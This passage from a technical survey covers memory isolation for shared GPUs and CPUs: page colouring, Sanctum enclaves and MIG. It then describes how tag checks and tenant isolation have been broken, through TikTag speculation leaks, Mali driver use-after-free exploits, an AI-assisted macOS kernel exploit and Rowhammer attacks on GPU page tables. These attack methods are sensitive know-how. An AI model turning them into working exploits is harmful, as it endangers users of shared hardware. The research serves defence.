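Kostas and colleagues propose a huge page that looks continuous to the program but consists of 4 KB physical pages spaced at regular intervals. With four colours, for example, it could use every fourth physical page. The system divides the 512 small pages into eight groups of 64, and each group can start anywhere suitable in memory. The TLB entry stores the eight starting points, from which the hardware calculates the rest:

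```
physical page = start of group + position in group × number of colours

small page 5:    group 0, position 5    1024 + 5 × 4 = 1044   (colour 0)
small page 70:   group 1, position 6    8194 + 6 × 4 = 8218   (colour 2)
```

The groups make it easier to find free memory. With 16 colours, each group needs a contiguous 4 MB block from which the system can pick its pages. An earlier design, Scattered Superpages, used one regular sequence for the whole huge page, which would need a contiguous 32 MB block. If the new design can't find suitable blocks, it uses coloured 4 KB pages instead.

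Kostas and colleagues built the operating-system part in Linux, but no processor has the necessary TLB, so they estimated the design's effect from measurements of six memory-intensive programs running beside others that competed for the cache. On average, coloured huge pages would reduce running time by 33.7% compared with uncoloured 4 KB pages. Ordinary huge pages alone reduced it by 21%, and colouring alone by 17.4%.

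Each entry in the second-level TLB would need about eight times as much space for its data. A GPU could benefit from the same idea, since NVIDIA's driver normally uses 2 MB pages. But regular spacing works only if a few known address bits determine the colour, which is usually not the case on GPUs.

### How researchers recovered the address maps of GPUs

An NVIDIA GPU divides its main memory into channels, each with its own part of the level-2 cache. Giving tenants different channels therefore separates their cache space and their memory traffic. However, the hardware hashes physical addresses to spread them evenly over all channels, so that a single kernel can use the full memory bandwidth. NVIDIA doesn't publish the hash function, which may change between GPU generations.

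In *Fractional GPUs*, Jain, Baek and colleagues (2019) wanted to share a GPU between programs that must finish on time, such as those in self-driving cars. They found that interference from other programs could make memory accesses more than 10 times slower, even when each program had its own computing units. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Any information on GPU on-die memory architecture?*, Jain says they studied the GTX 1070, GTX 1080 and Tesla V100.

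One method for recovering an address hash looks for pairs of addresses that slow each other down because they use the same cache line or the same bank of a memory chip. It assumes that the hash consists only of XOR operations. For example, if one bit of the channel number is the XOR of address bits 12, 15 and 19, then the XOR of those bits must be the same for any two addresses in the same channel. Each conflicting pair provides an equation of this kind, and enough equations reveal which address bits the hash uses.

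Knowing the hash let Jain and colleagues give each program 4 KB pages from its own part of the cache and memory. They also divided the computing units and adapted the machine-learning framework Caffe to use their system, Fractional GPUs. The running time of programs that shared a GPU varied by 135% on average under NVIDIA's MPS and by 9% under Fractional GPUs.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SGDRC*, tried the method on other GPUs, but it failed. An XOR hash naturally spreads addresses over a power-of-two number of channels, which suits the eight channels of a GTX 1080. The Tesla P40 has 12 channels and the RTX A2000 has six, so their hashes must include some other operation. A single false conflict can also spoil the method's equations, and about 1% of the conflicts they measured on one generation of GPUs and 5% on another were false.

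SGDRC makes no assumption about the form of the hash. It first reads the GPU's page tables to find the physical addresses of its test data, and then maps the channels as follows:

1. It finds addresses that conflict with a known address in a memory bank, and therefore belong to the same channel.
2. It uses these to collect enough addresses to fill that channel's whole part of the cache.
3. To test a new address, it reads the address once, reads the entire collection, and then reads the address again. If the last read is slow, the collection has pushed the data out of the cache, so the new address belongs to this channel.

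The third step still works despite false conflicts, because a few stray addresses can't fill another channel's cache. An attacker would use essentially the same method to observe a neighbour, but here the researchers own both sets of data.

Testing all 24 GB of the P40 this way would take more than a year. Zhang and colleagues instead spent a month per GPU model collecting 15,000 samples and training a neural network to predict the channel from the address. The network was correct for more than 99.9% of addresses outside its training data. The network then produced a table for the GPU's entire memory in an hour.

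Newer data-centre GPUs use yet another hash. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) found that the H20 uses XOR to produce one of 128 values, then maps these values to 96 cache slices. A computing unit takes about 276 clock cycles to read from the nearer half of the slices and 446 to read from the other half. A tenant's colours on such a GPU would therefore affect its speed as well as its isolation. Zhang and colleagues expect SGDRC to need slight changes to work on the similar A100 and H100.

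### Colours smaller than a page

Zhang and colleagues found that the channel can change every 1 KB. On the A2000, the largest useful unit for colouring is 2 KB, but the smallest page the GPU supports is 4 KB. A page contains more than one colour, so the driver can't separate tenants just by choosing pages.

SGDRC gives each tenant one half of a page and changes the tenant's kernels so that they skip the other half. In an array of 4-byte numbers, 512 numbers fill half a page. The new position of each number is:

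```
new position = i + (i rounded down to a multiple of 512)

i = 511    511 + 0   = 511     end of the first half-page
i = 512    512 + 512 = 1024    start of the next page's first half
```

In experiments, SGDRC ran urgent tasks beside batch jobs. The urgent tasks came from eight small neural networks, including MobileNetV3 for images and MobileBERT for text, and their requests followed a recording from Baidu's self-driving system. The batch jobs were ResNet-152, DenseNet-161 and BERT. When both ran together, batch jobs got a third of the memory channels and urgent tasks got the rest.

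Separate channels improved the 99th-percentile running time of the urgent tasks' kernels by an average of 28.7% on the P40 and 47.5% on the A2000. These figures are probably increases in speed. The paper describes them as reductions in time, but it also gives a maximum of 135%, and a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The complete system, which also divides the computing units, met its response-time targets for 99% of requests on average. Its total throughput was up to 1.47 times that of Orion, a scheduler that runs tasks together only if they are unlikely to interfere.

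The extra index calculations added 2.9% to kernels' running time but only about 0.5% to the time for a complete answer, because SGDRC colours only the data that is sensitive to memory contention. For batch jobs, it keeps two copies of this data, one spread over all channels and one in the third of the channels assigned to those jobs, so it can switch between them depending on whether an urgent task is running. These copies would almost double memory use if SGDRC didn't reuse temporary storage. SGDRC needs to generate the kernels itself, so it doesn't yet work with closed-source libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN.

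### What performance results imply for security

Both GPU projects aimed at predictable performance. Jain describes the separation in terms of performance, and Zhang and colleagues don't test any attacks. If all of Alice's data stayed in her own channels, Bob couldn't learn about her memory use by timing the level-2 cache. Complete colouring can reasonably be expected to provide this protection, but a good average speed is not enough to achieve it.

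SGDRC could still leak information between tenants in several ways. Data that isn't sensitive to contention can still use every channel. A batch job also gets more bandwidth when no urgent task is running, so its owner could tell from its speed when another tenant is active. The P40's memory has about 25 million pieces of 1 KB, and an error rate of just under 0.1% would put almost 25,000 of them in the wrong channel. These errors hardly affect performance, but an attacker might find a misplaced piece that shares cache space with the victim. The remaining 9% variation under Fractional GPUs could also carry some information, although an average doesn't show how much.

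SGDRC's division of pages creates a more serious problem if the tenants are hostile. Two tenants can map the same physical page and each use a different half. If Bob ran a kernel without the added index calculations, he could read or overwrite Alice's half, and the page table would allow it. SGDRC also puts all tasks into one CUDA context, which is roughly the GPU's equivalent of a process, so one task's fatal error can affect the others. Zhang and colleagues accept these risks because their compiler generates and checks the kernels. The design therefore suits a company that runs its own models better than a cloud provider whose customers supply their own code.

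Colouring by whole pages avoids the shared page, but it still doesn't check access rights. It can't stop stray writes to pages the program has mapped, so it also needs page tables, owner labels or another access check.

### Sanctum's coloured enclaves

*Sanctum* (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas, 2016) combined colouring with such a check to protect enclaves on a CPU, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Intel's SGX, the best-known enclave system of the time, was not designed to protect against side channels. In Sanctum, the operating system still proposes how to divide memory, but a trusted program called the security monitor, which has fewer than 5,000 lines of code, has to approve the division.

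Sanctum groups physical pages of the same colour into regions and gives each region to one enclave or to the operating system. An enclave's data therefore can't share a set in the last-level cache with anyone else's. A simulated machine with 4 GB of memory had 64 such regions of 64 MB each.

Each enclave has its own page tables, stored in its own regions. When the hardware reads a page-table entry, an added circuit does the following:

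```
r = region number in the entry's physical address
if bit r of the allowed-regions register is 0:
    mark the entry as invalid     # the access causes a page fault
```

Only the monitor can set this register. The colour also labels the owner, but the check happens during address translation, not at every access. Old translations in the TLB could bypass this check, so the monitor requires the operating system to remove them before a region changes owner. A filter in the memory controller limits devices to an approved range of memory, which stops them from reading an enclave directly.

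Ordinary colouring scatters pages of one colour through memory, but many devices need large contiguous buffers. Sanctum solves this by rearranging the page-number bits before they reach the cache. In the paper's example of a computer with 256 KB of memory and eight regions, the rearrangement raises the largest block that an operating system with four regions can allocate from 16 KB to 128 KB.

Sanctum doesn't colour the level-1 cache or the TLB, so the monitor flushes both whenever a core enters or leaves an enclave. Keeping the page tables inside the enclave matters too. According to *Volcano*, ordinary colouring doesn't stop Xlate, an attack that makes the memory management unit access the cache on the attacker's behalf.

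In simulation, most of the memory-intensive programs ran less than 3% slower in enclaves with a quarter of the last-level cache. The program most sensitive to cache size lost 23% of its performance when it had an eighth of the cache. The added circuits increased the number of logic gates in each core by less than 1%.

Sanctum doesn't prevent attacks that measure delays from competition for memory bandwidth, or attacks that deliberately flip bits. These gaps would matter on an AI accelerator, where many programs use most of the available bandwidth. An accelerator version would also need to divide the memory channels, which is much easier for the manufacturer, which knows its own hash function.

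### Colouring compared with MIG

NVIDIA's MIG makes this division in hardware. *STAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that each partition gets its own computing units, level-2 cache banks, memory controllers, memory buses and ports on the network that connects them. The smallest unit of computing power is a GPU processing cluster, according to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), and the A100 in that study has seven.

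MIG partitions still share some hardware. Each partition has its own first two levels of TLB, but all partitions share the third. Each third-level entry covers 16 neighbouring pages, so when one tenant evicts an entry, another can lose up to 16 translations at once. Li, Wang and colleagues found that this slowed programs in separate partitions of an A100. In simulation, their proposal for using the entries more efficiently improved performance by 28.7% on average. According to Colfax Research, a partition's performance can also depend on the GPU's power budget and its connection to the host. Shared hardware can also leak information, as happened with the counters on Grace Hopper.

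The fixed sizes of MIG partitions can waste memory and computing power. On a 40 GB A100, the smallest partition has a seventh of the computing power and 5 GB of memory, and the next sizes have 10 GB and 20 GB. The 17.4 GB Llama 3 model from the Ascend example fits into a 20 GB partition, with 2.6 GB left for conversations. A model that needs 12 GB would also require a 20 GB partition, leaving 8 GB unused. Two 20 GB partitions take up all the memory but only six-sevenths of the computing power.

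An operator also can't change MIG partitions while they are in use. *GPU-Virt-Bench* lists this as a limitation of MIG, along with the small number of GPUs that support it. If Alice's partition is idle, Bob's program can't use it to run faster.

Colouring offers more possible divisions, but it ties a tenant's share of the cache to its share of memory. On the A2000, which has six channels of 2 GB each, a tenant that needs 8 GB must have at least four channels, even if it rarely accesses that memory. Moving a tenant to other channels means copying its data, unless the system already keeps a second copy, as SGDRC does.

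| | SGDRC | Sanctum | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing NVIDIA GPUs, with a changed driver and kernels | Modified CPU, tested in simulation | Some NVIDIA data-centre and workstation GPUs |
| Divides | Computing units, level-2 cache and memory channels | Last-level cache and main memory | Computing units, level-2 cache and memory channels |
| Still shared | CUDA context, some physical pages and uncoloured data | Memory bandwidth | Third-level TLB, host connection and power |
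| Unit of memory | One channel, 2 GB on the GPUs tested | One region, 64 MB in the simulated machine | One fixed partition, at least 5 GB on a 40 GB A100 |
| Change of shares | While tasks run | After the owner gives up a region and the system clears old translations | Only when the partitions are idle |
| Direct access by a hostile tenant | Possible within shared pages | Blocked by the region check | Blocked by separate memory and page tables |

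## How have tag checks been bypassed?

Random tags stop an attack only if the attacker doesn't know them, the hardware checks every access, and the attack needs a pointer whose tag doesn't match the memory. Researchers have broken each assumption on phones and computers with MTE. The published attacks target CPUs, but two of them exploited a phone's GPU driver.

### Testing a tag without a crash

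A wrong guess at a tag usually crashes the program and may alert its owner. *TIKTAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test guesses on Google's Pixel 8 without crashing the program. The TikTag attack uses speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early, based on a prediction of what the program will do next.

Suppose a program reads an array element only if the index is within bounds. The processor may have to wait for the array's length to arrive from memory before it can check the index. To avoid the wait, it predicts the result of the check from earlier results and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards its work, but any data it loaded stays in the cache, where a program can detect it by timing its own reads.

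A tag mismatch in discarded work doesn't cause an exception, because the processor discards the access along with the rest of that work. The attacker can therefore provoke a wrong prediction that makes the processor access the target through a pointer with a guessed tag, and then access other memory that the attacker can time. This other memory will be in the cache if the guess was right, but often won't be if it was wrong. The attacker can try all 16 tags and repeat the measurements until the correct tag is clear.

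On the Pixel 8's Performance core, a tag mismatch makes the processor stop executing instructions ahead of time and stop prefetching (loading data that the program will probably need soon). Kim and colleagues found that the leak remained when they blocked only one of these effects and disappeared when they blocked both.

The processor probably does this to save work. According to an Arm patent, an invalid access during speculation can be a sign that the prediction was wrong, which would make running further ahead pointless. Kim and colleagues think the Pixel's core treats a tag mismatch as such a sign. This optimisation is useful in every checking mode, which would explain why they found the leak in both synchronous and asynchronous mode.

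The Pixel 8's Big cores leak tags through store-to-load forwarding. In some cases, a wrong tag blocks the forwarding during speculation, so the processor doesn't get the value in time to make the next access. The same combination of tag checks and forwarding slowed programs on AmpereOne.

Gorter and colleagues, the designers of StickyTags, independently found one version of the leak that involves speculation and prefetching. They suspected that mismatches caused congestion in the memory system, but tests by Kim and colleagues suggest that the cause is the processor stopping early. Google's Project Zero had looked for a speculative leak before either group without finding one. But a program that Kim and colleagues wrote to try random combinations of instructions found new variants within one to two hours, without any examples to start from.

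### Attacks on Chrome and the Linux kernel

An attacker who knows a tag still needs a bug to corrupt memory, such as the overflow from `scores` into `key`, but can choose when to trigger it. If the two objects have different tags, the attacker makes the program free and reallocate one of them, which gives it a new tag, and then tests the tags again. Once the tags match, the overflow passes the check. With random tags, the overflow would normally have a 15/16 chance of crashing the program, but here the tags only delay the attack.

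Kim and colleagues tried this on the Chromium browser, the open-source basis of Chrome, and on the Linux kernel. In the browser attack, the victim only has to visit a malicious website, whose JavaScript code then tests the tags. In the kernel attack, an ordinary app tries to gain higher privileges. The researchers ran each test 100 times on Pixel 8 phones:

| Target | Task | Success rate | Average time |
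|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Find one tag | 95% | 2.5 seconds |
| Chromium | Exploit an overflow | 97% | 16.1 seconds |
| Chromium | Exploit a use-after-free | 95% | 21.9 seconds |
| Linux kernel | Find one tag | 100% | 3.4 seconds |
| Linux kernel | Exploit a use-after-free | 97% | 6.9 seconds |

These are best-case results. The researchers planted the browser bugs and added functions that let their JavaScript control where objects were in memory. They also cleared the cache directly in Chromium, because the usual JavaScript method didn't work well enough on Android. A real attack would take longer and probably fail more often.

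The kernel result is weaker evidence. An app can't run its own code inside the kernel, so the attacker has to find existing kernel code that accesses memory in the right pattern. Kim and colleagues found one promising place, in the code for sound timers, but had to remove a line that ended the function early. They found other candidates but couldn't measure a leak in them. They therefore showed that a small change could make the kernel vulnerable, but didn't demonstrate a leak in an unmodified kernel.

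The researchers also tested Chrome's JavaScript engine on its own with Scudo, Android's allocator. When Scudo alternated odd and even tags, the overflow into a neighbouring object could never work. But alternation shortened the use-after-free attack from 10.7 seconds to 6.1, because a new object at the same position had only eight possible tags.

Longer tags would slow this attack down without stopping it. Finding one of 16 tags in the JavaScript engine took 3.04 seconds, or 0.19 seconds per value. If a processor with longer tags leaked them in the same way and at the same speed, trying every value would take:

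- 9-bit tags: 512 × 0.19 = 97 seconds
- 15-bit tags: 32,768 × 0.19 = 6,226 seconds, or about 1 hour and 44 minutes

An attacker who silently leaks a 15-bit tag avoids the thousands of crashes that guessing it would cause. It is unknown whether a GPU with Implicit Memory Tagging or a similar design would leak tags, because nobody has reported tests on such a chip.

### Keeping tags secret

Kim and colleagues reported the leak to Arm in November 2023, and Arm acknowledged and disclosed it the following month. Google's Chrome team confirmed the problem but decided not to fix it, because it doesn't intend the sandbox around the JavaScript engine to keep memory contents or tags secret. Chrome also didn't use MTE by default at the time. Google's Android team called the leak a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8, paid the researchers a reward, and decided to address it in Android's use of MTE.

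Software can block the leak with barriers, which are instructions that stop the processor from speculating past them. Barriers would be needed everywhere the leak can occur, and Kim and colleagues expect them to slow a browser considerably. The better solution is a processor that behaves the same way during speculation whether or not the tags match. For store-to-load forwarding, the processor would always forward the value. Kim and colleagues consider this safe because the mismatch occurs within one privilege level, so forwarding doesn't expose the kernel's data to an app.

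Apple says it designed its chips from the start so that tag values can't influence speculation. It had already seen a similar problem with pointer authentication, where timing differences could reveal a valid signature. This is the clearest published change in a chip released after the Pixel 8, but the claim is the manufacturer's own. It is unclear whether AmpereOne or the processors in later Pixel phones still have the leak.

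Apple also blocked some other ways to learn the tags or get around the checks. An attacker who could predict the random number generator would know future tags without measuring anything, so the system frequently reseeds the generator. A separate security monitor protects the memory that holds the tags, even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. When the kernel accesses memory for an app, the app's tag rules still apply, so the app can't use a system call to get around them.

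Spectre, a family of attacks that read secret data through speculation, is a harder problem. In the array example, the processor may predict that an invalid index is within bounds, read a secret beyond the array, and leave a trace in the cache that depends on the secret's value. If the secret is a pointer, the attacker learns its tag too. A processor can therefore leak tags even if it hides the result of every tag check.

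Apple says general defences against this version of Spectre are too slow for consumer devices. Its own defence limits which data a speculative read can reach, which Apple says has almost no effect on speed. An attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code in the target program to succeed more than 95% of the time. Apple notes an exception if one of these pieces is related to the bug the attacker wants to exploit.

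### Tag checks during speculation

Tags can also help defend against Spectre. *SpecASan* (Ganjisaffar, Mohmmadian Koruyeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a processor that enforces tag checks on speculative accesses. The access goes ahead if the tags match; otherwise, the processor waits until it knows whether its prediction was right. In the array example, the secret would usually have a different tag from the array, so the processor wouldn't read it or leave a trace in the cache.

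The delay seldom affects ordinary programs, because they rarely access memory with the wrong tag unless the processor has mispredicted. In simulation, SpecASan slowed single-threaded programs by 1.8% and multithreaded ones by 2.5%.

SpecASan doesn't prevent attackers from discovering tags as TikTag does, and Ganjisaffar and colleagues exclude attacks on the tags themselves. Their design lets a speculative access change the cache only if its tag is correct. TikTag measures this kind of difference, so SpecASan could make random tags easier to discover.

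The researchers suggest that software can assign tags by a fixed rule, as StickyTags does, so that an attacker gains nothing by learning them. This is reasonable for separating areas of memory with known tags, but less helpful for use-after-free errors, which StickyTags doesn't detect. A chip designer therefore has to choose what the tags are for. Apple's approach keeps tags out of speculative execution to keep them secret, while SpecASan uses them during speculative execution to protect other data.

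### Freed memory that the GPU could still reach

An attacker who can reach memory without a tag check doesn't need to know the tags. GitHub's *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8* describes how a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali GPU, CVE-2023-6241, let a malicious Android app take control of a Pixel 8 with MTE switched on in the kernel. Arm fixed the flaw in December 2023, a month after it was reported, and Android's update followed in March 2024.

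A phone's GPU uses the same main memory as the CPU but has its own page tables, which the driver manages. When the driver enlarged a region of GPU memory, it recorded the region's size and then briefly released the lock that stopped other threads from changing it. If the GPU caused the region to grow at that moment, the driver kept using the old size and could leave a gap in the page table. The code that later removed entries from the table didn't allow for gaps, so it missed some entries.

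As a result, the kernel reclaimed and reused physical pages while the GPU still had valid entries for them, which is a use-after-free of whole pages. The attacker arranged for one of these pages to become part of a GPU page table. By changing that table, the app could make the GPU access any kernel memory, including the kernel's own code.

MTE could not catch the exploit because the CPU never used a stale or out-of-bounds pointer, and the GPU reached the page through its physical address. GitHub's researcher wasn't sure whether MTE has any effect on GPU accesses, but the exploit needed no special steps to bypass MTE. Code that manages page tables has to use physical addresses at some point, and a mistake there can undermine checks that depend on pointers.

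When only the CPU checks tags, every other device with access to the same memory can bypass them. The tags on a page protect it only if the driver removes the device's access before the kernel reuses the page. An AI server with an Arm CPU and a separate GPU has the same weakness if the GPU can read and write host memory directly. An IOMMU would not help if the driver failed to remove an old mapping.

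Adding MTE's check to the GPU would not be enough to stop a hostile app, because the app could choose the tags in its own GPU commands. Owner labels would be more suitable because, if the kernel's pages had one label and the app's GPU requests had another, the hardware could refuse the access even if the page table allowed it. The labels would need to be finer than those in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which would put an ordinary kernel and its apps in the same "normal" world.

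GitHub expects accelerators and their drivers to remain an attractive target as protection on the CPU improves. Recent fixes support this. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) lists a buffer overflow in the GPU drivers, along with an out-of-bounds write and a use-after-free under Apple Neural Engine, the company's NPU. Apple says an app could have used any of the three to crash the system.

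### Freed memory in an app's own address space

A second flaw in the Mali driver, CVE-2025-0072, also gave an app control of a Pixel 8 with kernel MTE on, but this time the app reached the freed memory through the CPU. According to GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072*, the driver shares some pages with each app so that the app can send commands to the GPU. The app could make the driver replace its record of these pages with a record of new ones while the old pages were still in use. When the app then gave up the old pages, the driver used the new record and freed the new pages instead, which the app could still read and write.

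From there, the attack continued like the earlier one. A freed page became part of a GPU page table, and the app changed the table to reach the rest of the kernel's memory. Arm released a fix on 2 May 2025, almost five months after the report, and Android included it in that month's update. GitHub's researcher believes the exploit would also work on the Pixel 7 and Pixel 9 series with small changes. The Pixel 7 doesn't have MTE, so only a test on the Pixel 9 series would add evidence about tag checks.

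It is less obvious why MTE missed this attack, since the CPU made the access. The researcher first suspected the driver's private memory pool, because pages returned to it bypass the kernel's page allocator, which would normally change their tags. But when the researcher returned a page to the kernel's allocator before reusing it, MTE still didn't detect the attack.

The likely reason is that the driver put the physical page directly into the app's page table, so the app didn't need a kernel pointer to reach it. The researcher wasn't certain, but this explanation fits the way MTE works. If the driver's page-table entry lacked the "Normal-Tagged" attribute, the processor would have ignored the page's tag.

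This makes the second flaw more worrying for systems without a Mali GPU. Many drivers share pages with programs to avoid copying data, and the driver in an AI server might share a command queue or buffer with the serving program this way. An operator therefore can't assume that MTE covers all memory the CPU uses, even if every allocator on the machine supports tags.

### The exploit on Apple's M5

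Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) combines Enhanced MTE with allocators that separate objects by type and with the measures that keep tags secret. Apple's own team of attackers worked on it from 2020 to 2025. They tried to adapt real spyware attacks to MIE but could not rebuild any of them, even after substituting new bugs. Apple acknowledged that a few bugs survive MIE, such as overflows inside a single object, but called them extremely rare.

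In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit of memory corruption in the macOS kernel on an M5 with MIE. The exploit starts from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1, uses only normal system calls, and gains full administrator rights. Bruce Dang of Calif found the bugs on 25 April, and the exploit was working by 1 May.

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types. It was less able to bypass MIE by itself and needed human experts for that part.

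Calif calls the exploit "data-only". The term normally means that an attack changes a program's data without adding code or redirecting the program to other instructions. Such an attack avoids defences such as pointer authentication, which protects the order in which code runs, but not necessarily MTE, which checks accesses to data.

Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) published details of the two bugs in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* on 27 July, when Apple released the fixes in macOS 26.6. Tags don't directly catch either type of bug.

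CVE-2026-64704 is a type confusion in the Mac's software for SMB, a network file-sharing protocol. The Mac sends the server a request and keeps a small record that starts with a file number. If a malicious server sends back the wrong type of reply, the kernel reads the record as another type, which starts with a pointer. An app can choose the file number, so it can choose the pointer. Reading the record causes no tag mismatch because the kernel stays within the record's bounds.

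CVE-2026-64699 is an uninitialised read in the software for WebDAV, another protocol for remote files. The kernel sets aside a large buffer for the server's reply without clearing it. If the server reports success but sends no data, the kernel still passes the full requested length of the buffer to the app, including whatever the memory held before.

Blazakis and colleagues say that the SMB and WebDAV bugs together can let an attacker read and write kernel memory, but they don't say how the exploit passes the tag checks. When the kernel uses the false pointer from the SMB bug, the access should still fail if the pointer has the wrong tag. The WebDAV bug may have supplied the right tag, because leaked kernel memory can contain pointers together with their tags. The false pointer may also have led to memory that Apple doesn't tag, such as a large object.

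Calif planned to present the exploit at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and publish a full technical report afterwards. Its list of Apple research, which has entries up to 30 September, doesn't include that report. Calif does not claim to have discovered the tags through a side channel, although a reader commenting on the May announcement praised it for doing so.

Apple confirms both bugs in its macOS 26.6 advisory but describes their effects more mildly. It says the SMB bug could let an app crash the system and the WebDAV bug could let an app read kernel memory. Neither entry mentions administrator rights or MIE. This is consistent with Calif's account, because Apple describes each bug separately and the exploit needs both. Apple also credits several other finders with the SMB bug, including two researchers at Cisco Talos, so Calif was not the only group that could have built an attack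 on it.

Some third-party accounts cover a different bug, CVE-2026-28952, an integer overflow in the kernel. Apple's May advisory, posted to the Full Disclosure security mailing list, credits Calif, Claude and Anthropic Research with finding it. ironPeak reconstructed the bug from Apple's fix and warns that the M5 exploit used others. *Calif MIE, Part I* describes an outside attempt to have an AI agent build an exploit from the two bugs that the M5 exploit did use. That attempt may find another way past MIE, so it can't establish how Calif's exploit works.

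Calif sells security services and benefits from the publicity, but Apple's fixes and credits are good evidence that the bugs were real. The exploit shows that a small team with an AI model could defeat the kernel's protection in about a week. Calif expects AI to find many more bugs, some of which will be exploitable despite MIE. The exploit doesn't refute Apple's claim that MIE makes spyware much more expensive, because Calif's attacker can already run programs on the Mac and connect it to a malicious server, whereas spyware often has to break into a phone from outside first.

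| Bypass | Broken assumption | Remedy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTag and the leak found by the StickyTags designers | The attacker can't learn the tag | A processor whose speculation doesn't depend on tag checks, or barriers in software | Spectre and ordinary memory leaks can still reveal pointers and their tags |
| CVE-2023-6241 in the Mali driver | All accesses go through the CPU's tag check | The driver update; owner labels on memory and GPU requests | Other driver bugs may leave a device with access to freed pages |
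| CVE-2025-0072 in the Mali driver | The CPU checks tags on all the memory it uses | The driver update; removal of every mapping before a page is reused | Other drivers may share pages with programs without tag checks |
| Calif's exploit on the M5 | Memory corruption needs a pointer with the wrong tag | The fixes in macOS 26.6 | Other type confusions and memory leaks may allow similar attacks |

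## How has isolation between GPU tenants been broken?

GPU tenants rely on page tables to keep their data apart and on MIG to divide the hardware between them. Researchers have altered the page tables by disturbing the memory chips that hold them, and have passed information between MIG partitions through hardware and software that the partitions still share. Nobody appears to have tested tags, owner labels or page colours against these attacks, so whether they would have helped can only be inferred from how each mechanism works.

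### Bit flips from repeated reads

A memory chip stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Because the charge leaks away, the chip refreshes every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a type of memory common on workstation GPUs.

Activating a DRAM row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This is called Rowhammer. The program doesn't need access to the neighbouring row, so page-table permissions don't prevent the flip.

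Memory manufacturers responded with a defence called target row refresh. The chip monitors for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a few rows, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to use up its tracking capacity.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar reported the first bit flips in an NVIDIA GPU's memory. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and found eight flips in four banks, which are separate sections of a memory chip. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that the search took about 30 hours.

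Even one bit flip can damage a neural network. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, for example, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. GPUHammer changed the weights of another user's model in this way and made its predictions much less accurate, but it didn't let the attacker read the model or choose what to write.

Neither memory tags nor owner labels would have stopped this attack, because the attacker accesses only its own memory. Page colouring could have stopped it if each tenant had separate memory channels, because the rows next to the attacker's would then hold only the attacker's data. The separation would have to be complete. SGDRC, the colouring system for NVIDIA GPUs, leaves some data spread over all channels, where another tenant could still disturb it.

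### From damaged weights to altered page tables

Three attacks published in 2026 used bit flips to change page tables, which NVIDIA's driver keeps in GPU memory. If one bit of a physical page number in the table flips, the attacker's virtual address leads to a different page:

```
before:   virtual page 7 -> physical page 01100010   # attacker's data
after:    virtual page 7 -> physical page 01101010   # a page table
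```

If the new page contains one of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can write new entries there and map any page in the GPU's memory. A single bit flip in the right place therefore gives the attacker access to every tenant's data.

The difficult part is getting a page table into a row that the attacker can disturb. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found that the driver first puts page tables in a 2 MB region far from user data. When that region is full, the driver takes another from the memory it also uses for programs' data. An attacker can detect when this happens by timing memory allocations, and can free memory at the right time to influence which region the driver takes.

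With control of the page tables, GPUBreach read a language model's weights and secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. In another test, it changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the library that PyTorch uses for matrix arithmetic on NVIDIA GPUs. This reduced the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero. The change did not damage the models' weights, so checking them would not have revealed it.

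GDDRHammer disturbs a memory row from both sides, which is more effective than disturbing it from one. Hu and colleagues produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank, 64 times as many as GPUHammer. They tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable, so the problem isn't limited to a few faulty cards.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked a higher level of the page table, whose entries point to other page tables. A bit flip there makes the GPU use a false page table that the attacker has prepared in its own memory. The team found more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

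### Did the attackers need the IOMMU off?

An entry in an NVIDIA page table also specifies whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory. An attacker who controls the entry can change this setting to make the GPU access host memory. Unless the IOMMU is on, the attacker can access all of the host's memory this way.

According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later attack by the group behind GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge both took over the host with the IOMMU off. The GeForge slides confirm this. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on because it corrupts buffers that the GPU is allowed to write to. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of GPUBreach's designers, told The Hacker News (2026) that the last step to full control exploits memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

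The first two attacks need the IOMMU off and the third doesn't, as a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) correctly says. Some press accounts confuse these conditions. Tom's Hardware wrote that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", as if disabling the IOMMU made the attack harder.

| Attack | GPUs on which it worked | ECC | Access gained on the GPU | Host taken over |
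|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | None, but it damages other users' data | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | All memory | Yes, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly all the RTX A6000s tested | Off | All memory | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Off | All memory | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Off on all four, also on for the A6000 | All memory | Yes, in some cases with both ECC and the IOMMU on |

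### Which mechanism would have protected the page tables?

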